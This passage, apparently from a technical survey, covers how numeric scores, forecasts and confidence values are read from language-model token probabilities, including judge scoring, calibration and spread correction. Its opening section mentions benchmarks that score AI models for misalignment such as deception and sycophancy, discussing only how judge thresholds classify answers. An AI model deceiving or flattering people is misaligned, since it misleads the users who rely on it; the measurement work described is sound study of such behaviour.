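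Later studies read these scores in different ways. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the score that GPT-4o returns at a temperature of 0. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the probability-weighted mean. The code published with *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) calculates the same mean and discards an answer as a probable refusal if whole numbers have a total probability below 0.25.

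Because scores below 30 count as misaligned, the choice between the most likely score and the mean can change how an answer is classified. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to "20" and 0.4 to "50", the most likely score is 20, which counts as misaligned, but the mean is 32, which does not. If it gives 0.55 to "30" and 0.45 to "0", the most likely score is 30, which does not count as misaligned, but the mean is 16.5, which does.

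For a yes-or-no decision, the median fits better than the mean because it is below 30 exactly when at least half of the probability is on scores below 30. Reporting the probability of a score below 30 directly is another option, and would avoid turning a borderline case into a definite yes or no.

The thresholds also vary. *Inoculation Prompting* counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 50, and drops answers with a coherence score below 30. A coherent answer with an alignment score of 40 is therefore misaligned in that study but not under the original rule.

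Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, handle refusals more carefully. Their benchmark has 3,202 test questions covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The judge answers with a number from 0 to 100 or with the word REFUSAL if the tested model declined. From the judge's first token, they calculate the total probability on numbers and the probability of "REF", the start of the word REFUSAL. The reading then follows three rules:

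1. If the two together are below 0.25, they leave the answer out of the main analysis.
2. If "REF" has more probability than all the numbers combined, the answer is a refusal.
3. Otherwise, the score is the renormalised mean of the numbers.

This distinguishes a refusal from a judge's failure to follow the format, whereas the code in *Inoculation Prompting* treats the two alike. But the third rule doesn't account for how close the decision was. If the numbers have a total probability of 0.45 and a mean of 20, and "REF" has a probability of 0.40, the score is 20 and the answer counts as misaligned. A small change in the judge's probabilities would make the same answer count as a refusal, which is the desired behaviour for dangerous requests.

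The 0.25 cut-off is also lenient, since Lovering and colleagues consider even 0.30 uninterpretable. Rerunning an analysis with a stricter cut-off would show whether the results depend on the doubtful readings that 0.25 lets through.

### When the mode does as well, and what a fraction means

Using the mean instead of the mode improves accuracy little when a judge compares texts directly. In pairwise scoring without an explanation, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.4% with the mode and 87.6% with the mean. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rank several responses in one list, and the mode was slightly more accurate than the mean on two of three datasets, including MT-Bench (86.8% against 85.9%).

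Even there, the mean was useful because it shows how strongly the judge prefers one response. It had a lower squared error on all three datasets, for example 0.133 against 0.168 on MT-Bench. The written list is enough for someone who only needs the order, but the probabilities are better for measuring how close two responses are.

Using the mean can lower accuracy when the judge is poor. When Prometheus-2-7B named the better response on MT-Bench without an explanation, its accuracy was 43.0% with the mode and 33.4% with the mean, both below the 50% expected from guessing. With the mode, contradictory answers for the two orders of the responses count as a tie and score half a point. Averaging the distributions turns many of those ties into definite choices, which will mostly be wrong if the judge's weak preferences are mostly wrong. A judge is therefore worth testing on labelled examples to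 see whether it beats chance on the pairs where its stated scores tie.

A fractional score is also harder to explain. A scoring guide may define 3 as "correct but incomplete" and 4 as "complete with minor errors" but not describe 3.4. That score could come from a judge that gives 60% probability to 3 and 40% to 4, or from one that gives 60% to 5 and 40% to 1. Liu and colleagues give a similar example on a scale from 1 to 3, where a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 has the same mean as one that puts all of it on 2.

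Their experiments suggest that the mean and the mode complement each other. They trained a small model to combine the scores of six judges. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when the model received only the modes, 0.310 when it received only the means, and 0.367 when it received both. Publishing the mode beside the mean takes no extra work and gives readers a score that they can look up in the guide.

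## Forecasts and confidence percentages

Unlike a judge's score, a forecast can eventually be checked against a true answer. Some forecasts estimate a quantity, such as next month's rainfall, and others estimate the probability of an event. Quantities often have no fixed range, so a model may need several tokens to write one, and a few extreme answers can badly skew the mean. The early studies of language models as forecasters therefore used the median.

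### Continuing a series of numbers

Gruver and colleagues call their method LLMTime. It turns the past values of a series into text and has a language model continue the text, with no training on the series:

1. Rescale the values so that most of them are below 1, keep a fixed number of decimals, and drop the decimal point.
2. Put a comma between time steps. For GPT-3, also put a space between digits, so that each digit is its own token. With two decimals, 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 become "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". Llama 2 already has one token per digit, and adding spaces made its forecasts worse.
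3. Sample about 20 continuations.
4. Take the median of the samples at each time step as the forecast.

LLMTime was tested with GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B on three collections with 29 datasets in total. The comparison methods, such as the statistical model ARIMA, were fitted to the data they forecast. LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest average absolute error on each collection. Some of these series could have been in the models' training data, but LLMTime also did well on datasets too recent to have been included.

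On one collection of eight datasets, they also scored the whole distribution. One score was the log density of the true value. The other was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value is at most $z$, and the bracketed term is 1 if $z$ is at least the true value $y$ and 0 otherwise. At each $z$, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the value be at most $z$?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. If a forecast assigns probability 0.5 each to 10 and 12 degrees and the true temperature is 12, the CRPS is 0.5. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 11 would score 1.

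LLMTime beat all the comparison methods on both scores, by a wider margin than on absolute error. It also beat PromptCast, an earlier method that asks a model in words for the next values. But PromptCast also formats the numbers differently, so the wording of the request may not be the main reason LLMTime did better.

More capable models gave better forecasts only among base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. GPT-4 had a clearly worse (higher) CRPS than GPT-3, and the chat versions of Llama 2 generally did worse than the base versions. Gruver and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is the cause. They also attribute GPT-4's result to its tokenizer, which makes it hard to write numbers one digit at a time.

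### Predictions guided by text

LLM Processes, a method by Requeima and colleagues, extends this from time series to any set of paired values. The prompt lists known pairs, such as a house's features and its price, and ends with a new input whose value the model must predict. The researchers usually drew 50 samples for each prediction and took the median.

One study compared the Mixtral 8×7B model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a smooth curve with error bars, on 12 artificial functions. The language model gave the true values a higher average density on 10 functions, and its median had an equal or lower absolute error on 8. A better density score didn't always come with a more accurate median. On an S-shaped curve, the language model had the better density score but the larger error, 0.51 against 0.37.

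One of their experiments compares the median with the method from the 2024 study *From Words to Numbers*, which asks the model for a single number. Both methods used Llama 2 7B and the same data, with 50 known pairs and one unknown value in each of 100 trials. The median was closer to the truth in 78 trials, and its average error was 0.836, compared with 3.137 for the single answer.

The prompts also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the median. That would require taking the single answer and the samples from the same prompt. Requeima and colleagues sorted the known pairs by their distance from the new input, and the other method did not. They give this sorting as one of two reasons for their advantage, and in their earlier experiments it beat both random and sequential order.

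A language model's advantage over a statistical method is that it can use words. Given the same two data points, Llama 3 70B put about half of its probability below zero when the prompt described daily temperatures in Montreal in January, but moved that half above zero when the prompt described May. When a version of Mixtral predicted American house prices from ten examples, adding extra features as bare numbers didn't improve its predictions, but labelling them in the prompt, for instance as living space or number of bedrooms, did.

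Text in the prompt doesn't always correct the model's estimates enough. When the prompt described monthly rainfall in San Diego, the model reproduced the seasonal pattern, but its median estimate stayed too close to the two example values.

### From quantities to events

*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) divides later research into fine-tuning models on time series and prompting them without training, and notes that prompting may be less accurate on specialised data. Benchmarks of world events often don't score distributions over quantities. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, calculates Brier and log scores for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but not for questions about quantities.

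Another common approach is to turn a quantity into a yes-or-no question. ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions, asks whether a share price or an economic statistic will be above its current value on a later date. A number distribution answers every such question at once. If $q_k$ is the probability of the number $k$, the probability of exceeding a threshold $v$ is

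$$P(Y>v)=\sum_{k>v}q_k$$

Answers computed from a single probability distribution can't contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. A model can make this error when it answers the two questions separately, but not when both answers come from a single distribution over the margin of victory.

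The distribution can come from a statistical model instead of a language model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that searches the web. For one source of economic and weather-like series, the agent uses a simple statistical model of past values because the language model had struggled to interpret the raw data.

### Three readings of an event's probability

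Suppose a model has to forecast whether a bridge will reopen by June. There are three ways to get a probability from it:

| Reading | What the model gives | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "Yes" | "Yes" 0.66, "No" 0.22, other tokens 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.88 = 75% |
| Written percentage | "70" | 70% |
| Mean over percentage tokens | "70" 0.5, "60" 0.2, "75" 0.1, "80" 0.1, "30" 0.1 | 65.5% |

Forecasters were already using two methods with GPT-3. They either compared the combined probability of "Yes" and "yes" with that of "No" and "no", or ended the prompt with "Probability in %:" and let the model fill in the number.

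The weight on "Yes" is a forecast only if the model divides its weight between the answers according to how likely each one is. Suppose the chance of reopening is 30%. A model that imitates how such questions turn out would put 30% of its weight on "Yes", while a model that always gives the more likely answer would put almost none there. Training can remove this ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with a penalty that includes the Brier score of its weight on "Yes". That score is lowest on average when the weight equals the event's true probability.

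The third reading has a justification from probability theory. If the distribution over percentages represents uncertainty about the event's probability $p$, the probability of the event itself is the mean:

$$P(\text{event})=\mathbb{E}[p]$$

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train a small model to turn another model's written forecast into a distribution over the event's probability, and they use the same formula to report its mean. They note that outcomes alone can't show how wide the distribution should be, because each event happens only once, and a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean of 0.6 both imply a 60% chance. They therefore also train on the spread of human forecasts.

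The premise is uncertain for the tokens a language model writes. In the example, the 0.1 probability on "30" could reflect real doubt about whether the bridge will reopen, or it could reflect confusion about whether the question asks for the chance of reopening or of staying closed. The mean is the same in either case. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses such a distribution, over the tokens from 0 to 100, to train a model's confidence in its answers, and the same problem can arise there.

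A fourth figure is the average probability of all the tokens in a model's answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports this average alongside a yes-or-no prediction and a written likelihood from 1 to 10. Tokens that carry no forecast inflate the average. If a model writes "No" with probability 0.6, then a full stop with 0.98 and an end marker with 1, the average is 0.86. The average also reflects confidence in the answer given, not the probability of the event, so a high value after "No" means that the event is unlikely.

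Researchers often choose how to read a model's estimate based on what they can access. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models can update their beliefs in an animal-guessing game. For models without reasoning, it uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes", and for reasoning models, it uses the probability the model writes in its answer. If the two groups perform differently, the difference in method could be part of the reason.

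The confidence a model writes and the token probabilities of its answer aren't interchangeable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in written confidence. The probabilities were still informative about correctness, since a correct answer had a higher average log-probability than a wrong one in about 75% of pairs.

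### Weighting the digits of a confidence percentage

Merdjanovska and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a written percentage and a mean over its digits. They had models classify texts from four datasets and state a confidence in each label. Two of the datasets covered sentiment, one covered product searches and one covered question topics.

The written percentages were very coarse. On SST-2, one of the sentiment datasets, Qwen3-32B used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, which held for both models with reasoning on or off.

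Coarse confidence values are a problem for anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a person. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Rejecting 39.7%, the next possible cut-off, raised it to 98.7%. Someone who needed 98% had to reject another 16% of all cases, because no confidence value lay between the two cut-offs.

With each written digit replaced by its expected value, using the independent-digit shortcut described earlier, Qwen3-32B produced at least 630 different confidence values on each dataset instead of at most 12. On SST-2, it reached 98% accuracy after rejecting 28.1% of cases.

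The main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw the curve, one rejects the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the rest against the share rejected. A larger area means that low confidence picks out wrong answers better. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. These are averages for Qwen3-32B, and the cost is relative to asking for the label alone:

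| Method | Area | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.652 | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four sampled labels | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Written percentage | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a percentage | 0.73 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Mean of four sampled percentages | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
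| Digits weighted by probability | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Weighting the digits by their probabilities raised the area under the curve from 0.713 to 0.736 with no extra compute. Averaging four sampled percentages did about as well but took four times as much compute.

Calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 before weighting to 0.234 after. Both are worse than the error from random numbers. If a model writes 95% for answers that are right 70% of the time, weighting the digits might lower its confidence to 93%, which leaves most of the gap. Weighting helped by separating answers that had the same written percentage.

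Some of that gain comes from having fewer ties, regardless of what information the digits carry. The area depends on how one draws the curve between the available cut-offs. Merdjanovska and colleagues draw it in steps, so accuracy stays flat until the next cut-off. Many earlier studies drew straight lines, which favours coarse scores. Suppose 80% of answers share the top confidence and 70% of those are correct. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected, so a straight line to that point adds 0.12 to the area, although no cut-off could achieve the accuracies along the line. Agreement among four samples ranked first of the five existing methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683.

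The AUROC is a better check on the information in the digits, because breaking ties at random wouldn't change it on average. It rose from 0.661 to 0.670, so the digit probabilities seem to carry a little information about which answers are right. Asking for two guesses did better on both AUROC and calibration, and it needs no token probabilities.

### The missing test on real events

No published study appears to have compared the mean over percentage tokens with the written percentage on resolved events. The classification results may not carry over to forecasts, because a model's confidence in a label is different from its estimate of how likely a future event is.

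The mean could still help, because the estimate closer to the true frequency of such events has the lower expected Brier score. In the bridge example, if such bridges reopen 60% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.250 for the written 70% and 0.243 for the mean of 65.5%.

A difference this small takes many questions to detect. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, the mean is exactly 30%, and the other estimate differs from it by 5 percentage points. Using the mean then improves the expected Brier score by $0.05^2=0.0025$. The improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so it takes roughly 1,300 resolved questions for the average improvement to be twice its standard error. If the estimates differ by 10 points, about 340 questions are enough.

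Those gains would matter because many forecasters' scores are close together. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models for written probabilities on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. On recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall frequency of "Yes" as the forecast for every question gave a score of about 0.216.

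### Pooling repeated forecasts

Current forecasting systems get a similar kind of average by running a model several times and combining the percentages it writes. If the runs differed only in the final number, their average would estimate the mean over percentage tokens. But they also differ in what the model searches for and how it reasons, and a single reading of the token probabilities misses that variation. Murphy shows five runs on one question that all started at 50% and diverged to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points as their searches found different evidence.

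The squared-error formula given earlier implies that the Brier score of the average forecast is lower than the average Brier score of the runs by exactly the variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore helps more when the runs disagree more. If five runs give 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and the event happens, their average Brier score is 0.11 and the variance is 0.02, so the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

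Yuan and colleagues measured the gain from averaging forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, using GPT-5.1 with web search. The Brier score was 0.152 for one forecast and 0.142 for the mean of ten. By the formula, a gain of 0.010 means the runs typically differed from their average by about 10 percentage points.

Averaging runs helps less when they already agree. Murphy's agent keeps a written summary of the evidence and a current probability, which it updates after each search. On prediction-market questions, adding this summary reduced the typical standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.094 to 0.030. The variance, and so the possible gain from averaging, fell to about a tenth of its previous value. The forecasts also became more accurate.

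Murphy also tried averaging the logits of the forecasts, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converting the result back to a probability. This keeps confident forecasts closer to 0 or 1. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and defaults to 50%, the ordinary mean is 86% and the logit mean is 91%. Murphy describes a small benefit in the main results, but writes in the appendix that logit averaging was not consistently better.

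A more elaborate option is to have another model combine the forecasts. Yuan and colleagues gave their fine-tuned Qwen model GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for each question and several related ones, about seven questions in total, and read the probability Qwen assigned to "Yes". They also gave GPT-5.1 the same material, but asked it to write out a probability because it doesn't reveal the token probabilities needed for the first method.

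| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One written forecast from GPT-5.1 | 0.152 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.1, written after seeing the related forecasts | 0.143 |
| Mean of ten written forecasts from GPT-5.1 | 0.142 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, with GPT-5.1's reasoning | 0.138 |

The best score, 0.138, comes from the probability on "Yes", but that doesn't show that this reading is better than a written percentage. Qwen was trained on resolved questions, unlike GPT-5.1, and it lost most of its advantage without GPT-5.1's reasoning. The difference from simple averaging, which scored 0.142, could also be chance (p = 0.21). The fine-tuned model did give more consistent answers. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the model reduced the squared error in that sum by 89%, compared with 76% for averaging.

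Other researchers pool forecasts from different models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one, using 70 forecasters in 16 groups. The researchers used a separate set of questions to learn how much weight to give each model. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model, and in all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. But each group had about 70 pairs, so if the best pair is picked by its score on the test questions, it will look good partly by chance. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently improve the forecasts.

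## Whether the number distributions are calibrated

The mean of a distribution can be more accurate than the stated number even when the distribution is badly wrong. Reporting a range or finding the estimates that need a second look requires more of the distribution to be right.

### Three tests that can disagree

For numeric answers, calibration can mean three things:

- Unbiased mean: over many questions, the errors of the mean average out to zero.
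- Informative spread: the mean misses by more when the distribution is wider. Ideally, questions with a variance of $\sigma^2$ also have an average squared error of $\sigma^2$.
- Coverage: ranges that hold 80% of the probability contain the true value 80% of the time.

Suppose three models estimate ten quantities, five easy and five hard. Models A and B make the same errors: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the easy questions, and −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 on the hard ones. Model C's estimates are all 3 higher than theirs. Each model gives a range around each estimate that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

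| Model | Average error | Range, easy questions | Range, hard questions | True values inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ±7 | ±7 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 0 | ±1 | ±5 | 6 of 10 |
| C | +3 | ±4 | ±8 | 8 of 10 |

Model A is unbiased and has the right coverage, but its ranges don't separate the easy questions from the hard ones. Model B's ranges do separate them, but they are too narrow. Model C's only problem is bias, which wouldn't change a ranking but would misclassify items near a cut-off.

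A distribution can also accurately predict which numbers a model would write even if those numbers are wrong. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports 90.4% to 91.8% coverage for its 90% ranges on two Llama models. Because those ranges predict the model's own answers, their coverage would be just as good if every answer were wrong.

### Coverage on estimation questions

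Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested how often ranges from GPT-4o mini contained the true answer to 500 questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is an exponent, so 13 means $10^{13}$. They asked the model to write a range and also built one from its token probabilities. To build it, they took the 20 most probable first tokens, kept the whole numbers and renormalised their probabilities. They then selected numbers, most probable first, until their total probability passed the target coverage. The range runs from the smallest selected number to the largest.

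| Target | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage of token-probability ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The written ranges hardly changed with the target. The token-probability ranges came closer to meeting it, but at a target of 99% they still missed the true value 10% of the time instead of 1%.

Wider ranges always cover more, so the researchers also used the Winkler score, for which lower is better. For a target of $1-\alpha$, it adds the width of the range to $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. At the 99% target, the token-probability ranges scored 191 and the written ones 238. At the 90% target, the token-probability ranges did worse, scoring 33 against 28 for the written ones.

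Two details make these figures hard to interpret. The paper describes tuning a temperature on 500 other questions but also states that the method needs no such data, so it is unclear whether the coverage was measured with the tuned temperature. Answers below 1 have negative exponents, and if the minus sign is a separate token, the probabilities at the first position don't show which number follows it.

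### Marbles, dice and cards

We rarely know the right distribution for a single real-world question, but a prompt can specify it. Lovering and colleagues described a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and asked for the colour of one drawn at random. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the right value is about 50%. A rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour was closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 chat models, both on marbles and on similar word problems.

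Their third task has a known correct distribution, because the model continues a sentence about drawing a whole number at random from a short interval. The correct distributions had an average entropy of 2.27 bits, equivalent to about five equally likely numbers. GPT-4o's entropy was 0.92 bits too low, which leaves the equivalent of two or three numbers, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 1.54 bits too low, which leaves fewer than two. The older Mistral-7B-v0.1 had almost exactly the right entropy and the smallest error. A model with too little entropy can still have the right mean, for example if it should draw from 2, 3 and 4 but puts all its probability on 3.

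*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten familiar games of chance, running each game five times with plain wording and five times with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Asked to roll a six-sided die, both models answered 4 all ten times. GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of 0.96 with the plain wording and 0.92 for a "fair" die, instead of the correct 0.17. Asking for fairness usually moved GPT-4.1's probabilities slightly closer to the correct values. Its probability for the playing card it chose fell from 0.4 to 0.13, still well above the correct 0.02.

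The DeepSeek figures need more caution. The reported average probability of its die roll was 0.3 with the plain wording and 0.59 with "fair". With those probabilities, ten 4s in a row would happen less than once in 5,000 attempts, so the figures may not describe how the model chose its answers.

A distribution can have a roughly correct mean but far too little spread, as GPT-4.1's does for a die roll. It puts a probability of 0.96 on 4, so its mean lies between 3.88 and 4.08, while the true mean is 3.5. Predicting real rolls with the model's mean instead of 3.5 would raise the expected squared error from 2.92 to at most 3.26. But the distribution's standard deviation is at most 0.6, compared with 1.7 for a real die.

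The two models' token probabilities were wrong, even though both models gave the correct odds in words when Toney-Wails and Wails discussed the games with them.

More recent open models also concentrate their probability on a few options. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on open choices such as numbers, dates and baby names. Before extra training, the model's distributions averaged 30% of the entropy of a uniform distribution.

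### Digit preferences

Language models also favour certain numbers whatever the question, probably in part because of their training text. In many collections of real-world data, the first digit follows Benford's law, under which a number starts with the digit $d$ with probability $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, or 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte training corpus.

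In the arithmetic tests described earlier, models wrote too many small digits. When Mistral-7B got an answer wrong, its first wrong digit was even more skewed towards small digits. If the same is true of estimates, this skew would lower the mean most on questions where the model is least sure.

In a test of the cause, switching off the 0.01% of neurons most strongly tied to the digit 1 cut the share of 1s in Mistral's answers on one task from 21.6% to 10.7%. Some wrong answers became right, but accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on every reported task, sometimes for the worse. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

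A preference for round numbers can instead narrow the distribution without changing its mean. Lovering and colleagues note that numbers ending in 5 are more common in training text than numbers ending in 7. Suppose a model would otherwise spread its probability evenly from 68 to 72, but puts it all on 70. The mean is still 70, but the standard deviation falls from 1.4 to 0. Such rounding would explain why judges still produce many ties on a scale from 1 to 99, and why written confidence takes so few values.

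On short rating scales, different models are biased towards different numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) asked five open models for random scores. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus tended towards the highest scores, Gemma 2 towards both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral towards 1. These biases changed when the prompt also described a judging task, so a correction measured on one task may not work for another.

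### Before and after post-training

There is a theoretical reason to expect a base model, which only continues text, to be well calibrated before post-training turns it into an assistant that follows requests. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability whenever it is 70% would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should already have made this easy improvement. The argument works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

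To test this, they sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often it was correct. The models had 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not. A bare number is the kind of short answer for which the base models were calibrated.

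These tests measure only whether the most common answer is right as often as its share suggests, so they count 8 and 80 as equally wrong when the truth is 7. The theory also allows other groupings, such as "at most 50" and "above 50". Calibration for groups like these would come much closer to correct interval coverage, but it is a separate prediction that needs its own test.

Evidence that post-training harms calibration goes back to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compared the model before and after. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found a related difference in Llama 2, also from 2023. The base model was well calibrated on single wordings of a question, and the chat version's answers varied more with the wording. In Lovering and colleagues' random draws, the chat versions of eight open models averaged 1.19 bits less entropy than the base versions. All these models are now old, and outsiders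 could repeat the tests on GPT-6 Astra only by sampling its answers.

Part of the harm may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, which leaves open whether the models are miscalibrated outside it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises that paper's finding that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. With an open-weight model, one can compare the spread of the number distribution inside and outside the chat format.

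### The case against reading token probabilities as beliefs

The tests so far assume that token probabilities should match the world. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reject that assumption. They separate three tasks that a language model can perform:

- Estimating a distribution of text: the probabilities should match how often people write each continuation.
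- Predicting a response: the model should give the best answer, so the probability should go to that answer.
- Reporting a probability: the answer is itself a statement such as "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing heads on every toss is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model rewarded for correct guesses should therefore give "heads" a probability near 1, even if it could state the odds perfectly.

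Even a model that only imitates text can have the wrong probabilities, because how often people write about something doesn't always match how often it happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention the colour of a yellow one.

The probability a model gives an answer matches the probability of the event only if the model's estimate of the event is right and the model chooses its answers in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy works against the second condition. Wagner and Abend therefore call the supposed overconfidence of post-trained models a "category error" by researchers, and recommend asking the model to state the probability in words or numbers. They accept that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but argue that better models can fix this without a change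 in what the training rewards.

The argument explains some of the test results well. With 99 red marbles and 98 blue ones, red is the better guess, so a probability of 99.7% for red is close to ideal if the goal is to guess correctly. The argument doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini often chose the colour mentioned first, regardless of the numbers. It also doesn't justify always answering 4 when asked to simulate a fair die roll, since the best response to that request is a random one.

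It is less clear whether base models are calibrated. Wagner and Abend expect a base model to produce a concentrated distribution when a prompt asks for a prediction, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated on question answering. A possible explanation is that answers in the training text mostly come from people who know them, and only rarely from people making their best guess.

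### How far the argument reaches a mean

Wagner and Abend mention a detail of post-training that matters for means. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the probability doesn't all go to one answer. In the usual form of this training, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible distribution is

$$\pi(k)\propto\pi_0(k)\,e^{r(k)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ before this training and $r(k)$ is the expected reward for answering $k$.

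Suppose the reward is the negative of the squared error, the true average for such questions is 50, and the original distribution is bell-shaped with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. With $\beta=200$, the new distribution has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The mean is closer to the true average, but the spread has narrowed even though the outcome is as uncertain as before. A weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) would narrow it further, so the standard deviation partly reflects the developer's choice of $\beta$ rather than the model's uncertainty.

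The effect on the mean depends on the reward. If only exact answers earn a reward, the same formula moves probability towards the most likely value. In the keyboard review example, where the mean was 3.2 stars and the mode was 5, the mean would move towards 5 and its expected squared error would rise. Rewards based on human preferences may follow neither pattern.

Wagner and Abend raise a more direct challenge in an appendix. They argue that if a model's task is to predict, its probabilities reliably show only which answer it ranks first, and nothing ensures that the rest are meaningful. A mean depends on those other probabilities, but they can still be informative. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for two responses, comparing its mean scores identified the better response 72% of the time, as described earlier. A mean can thus be a useful estimate even if it isn't something the model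 believes, just as a weighted sum of exam marks can predict job performance. Its usefulness has to be checked on each task against known answers.

The objection is weaker when the requested number is a percentage. Each candidate, such as "60%" or "70%", is then an explicit report of the kind Wagner and Abend recommend, and the mean averages these reports. If post-training has put nearly all the probability on one report, the mean is almost the same as the written percentage, so using it does no harm. The objection still applies to the spread, because a probability of 0.99 on "70%" doesn't show that 70% is well founded.

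### Correcting the spread

The simplest correction is to fit a temperature on questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest average Winkler score on their 500 training questions. A temperature above 1 widens distributions that are too narrow. Fewer questions may be enough because there is only one setting to fit, but the best temperature differs between tasks, as the PaLM-2 experiments showed. Changing the temperature doesn't move the mean of a symmetric distribution, so it can't remove a bias in that mean.

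Conformal prediction corrects the coverage directly. For each of $n$ questions with known answers, one computes how far the true value lies outside the range, counting it as negative if it lies inside. Sorting these distances from smallest to largest, one takes the distance at position

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and extends every new range by that amount at both ends. If the new questions resemble the old ones, average coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$. The position exists only if $n$ is at least 9 for 90% ranges and at least 99 for 99% ranges.

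Applying this method to GPT-4o mini's written 99% ranges reduced their Winkler score from 238 to 109, well below the 191 for token probabilities. But the method adds the same amount to every range, so it can correct average coverage without helping to identify which questions are hard.

### Removing digit preferences

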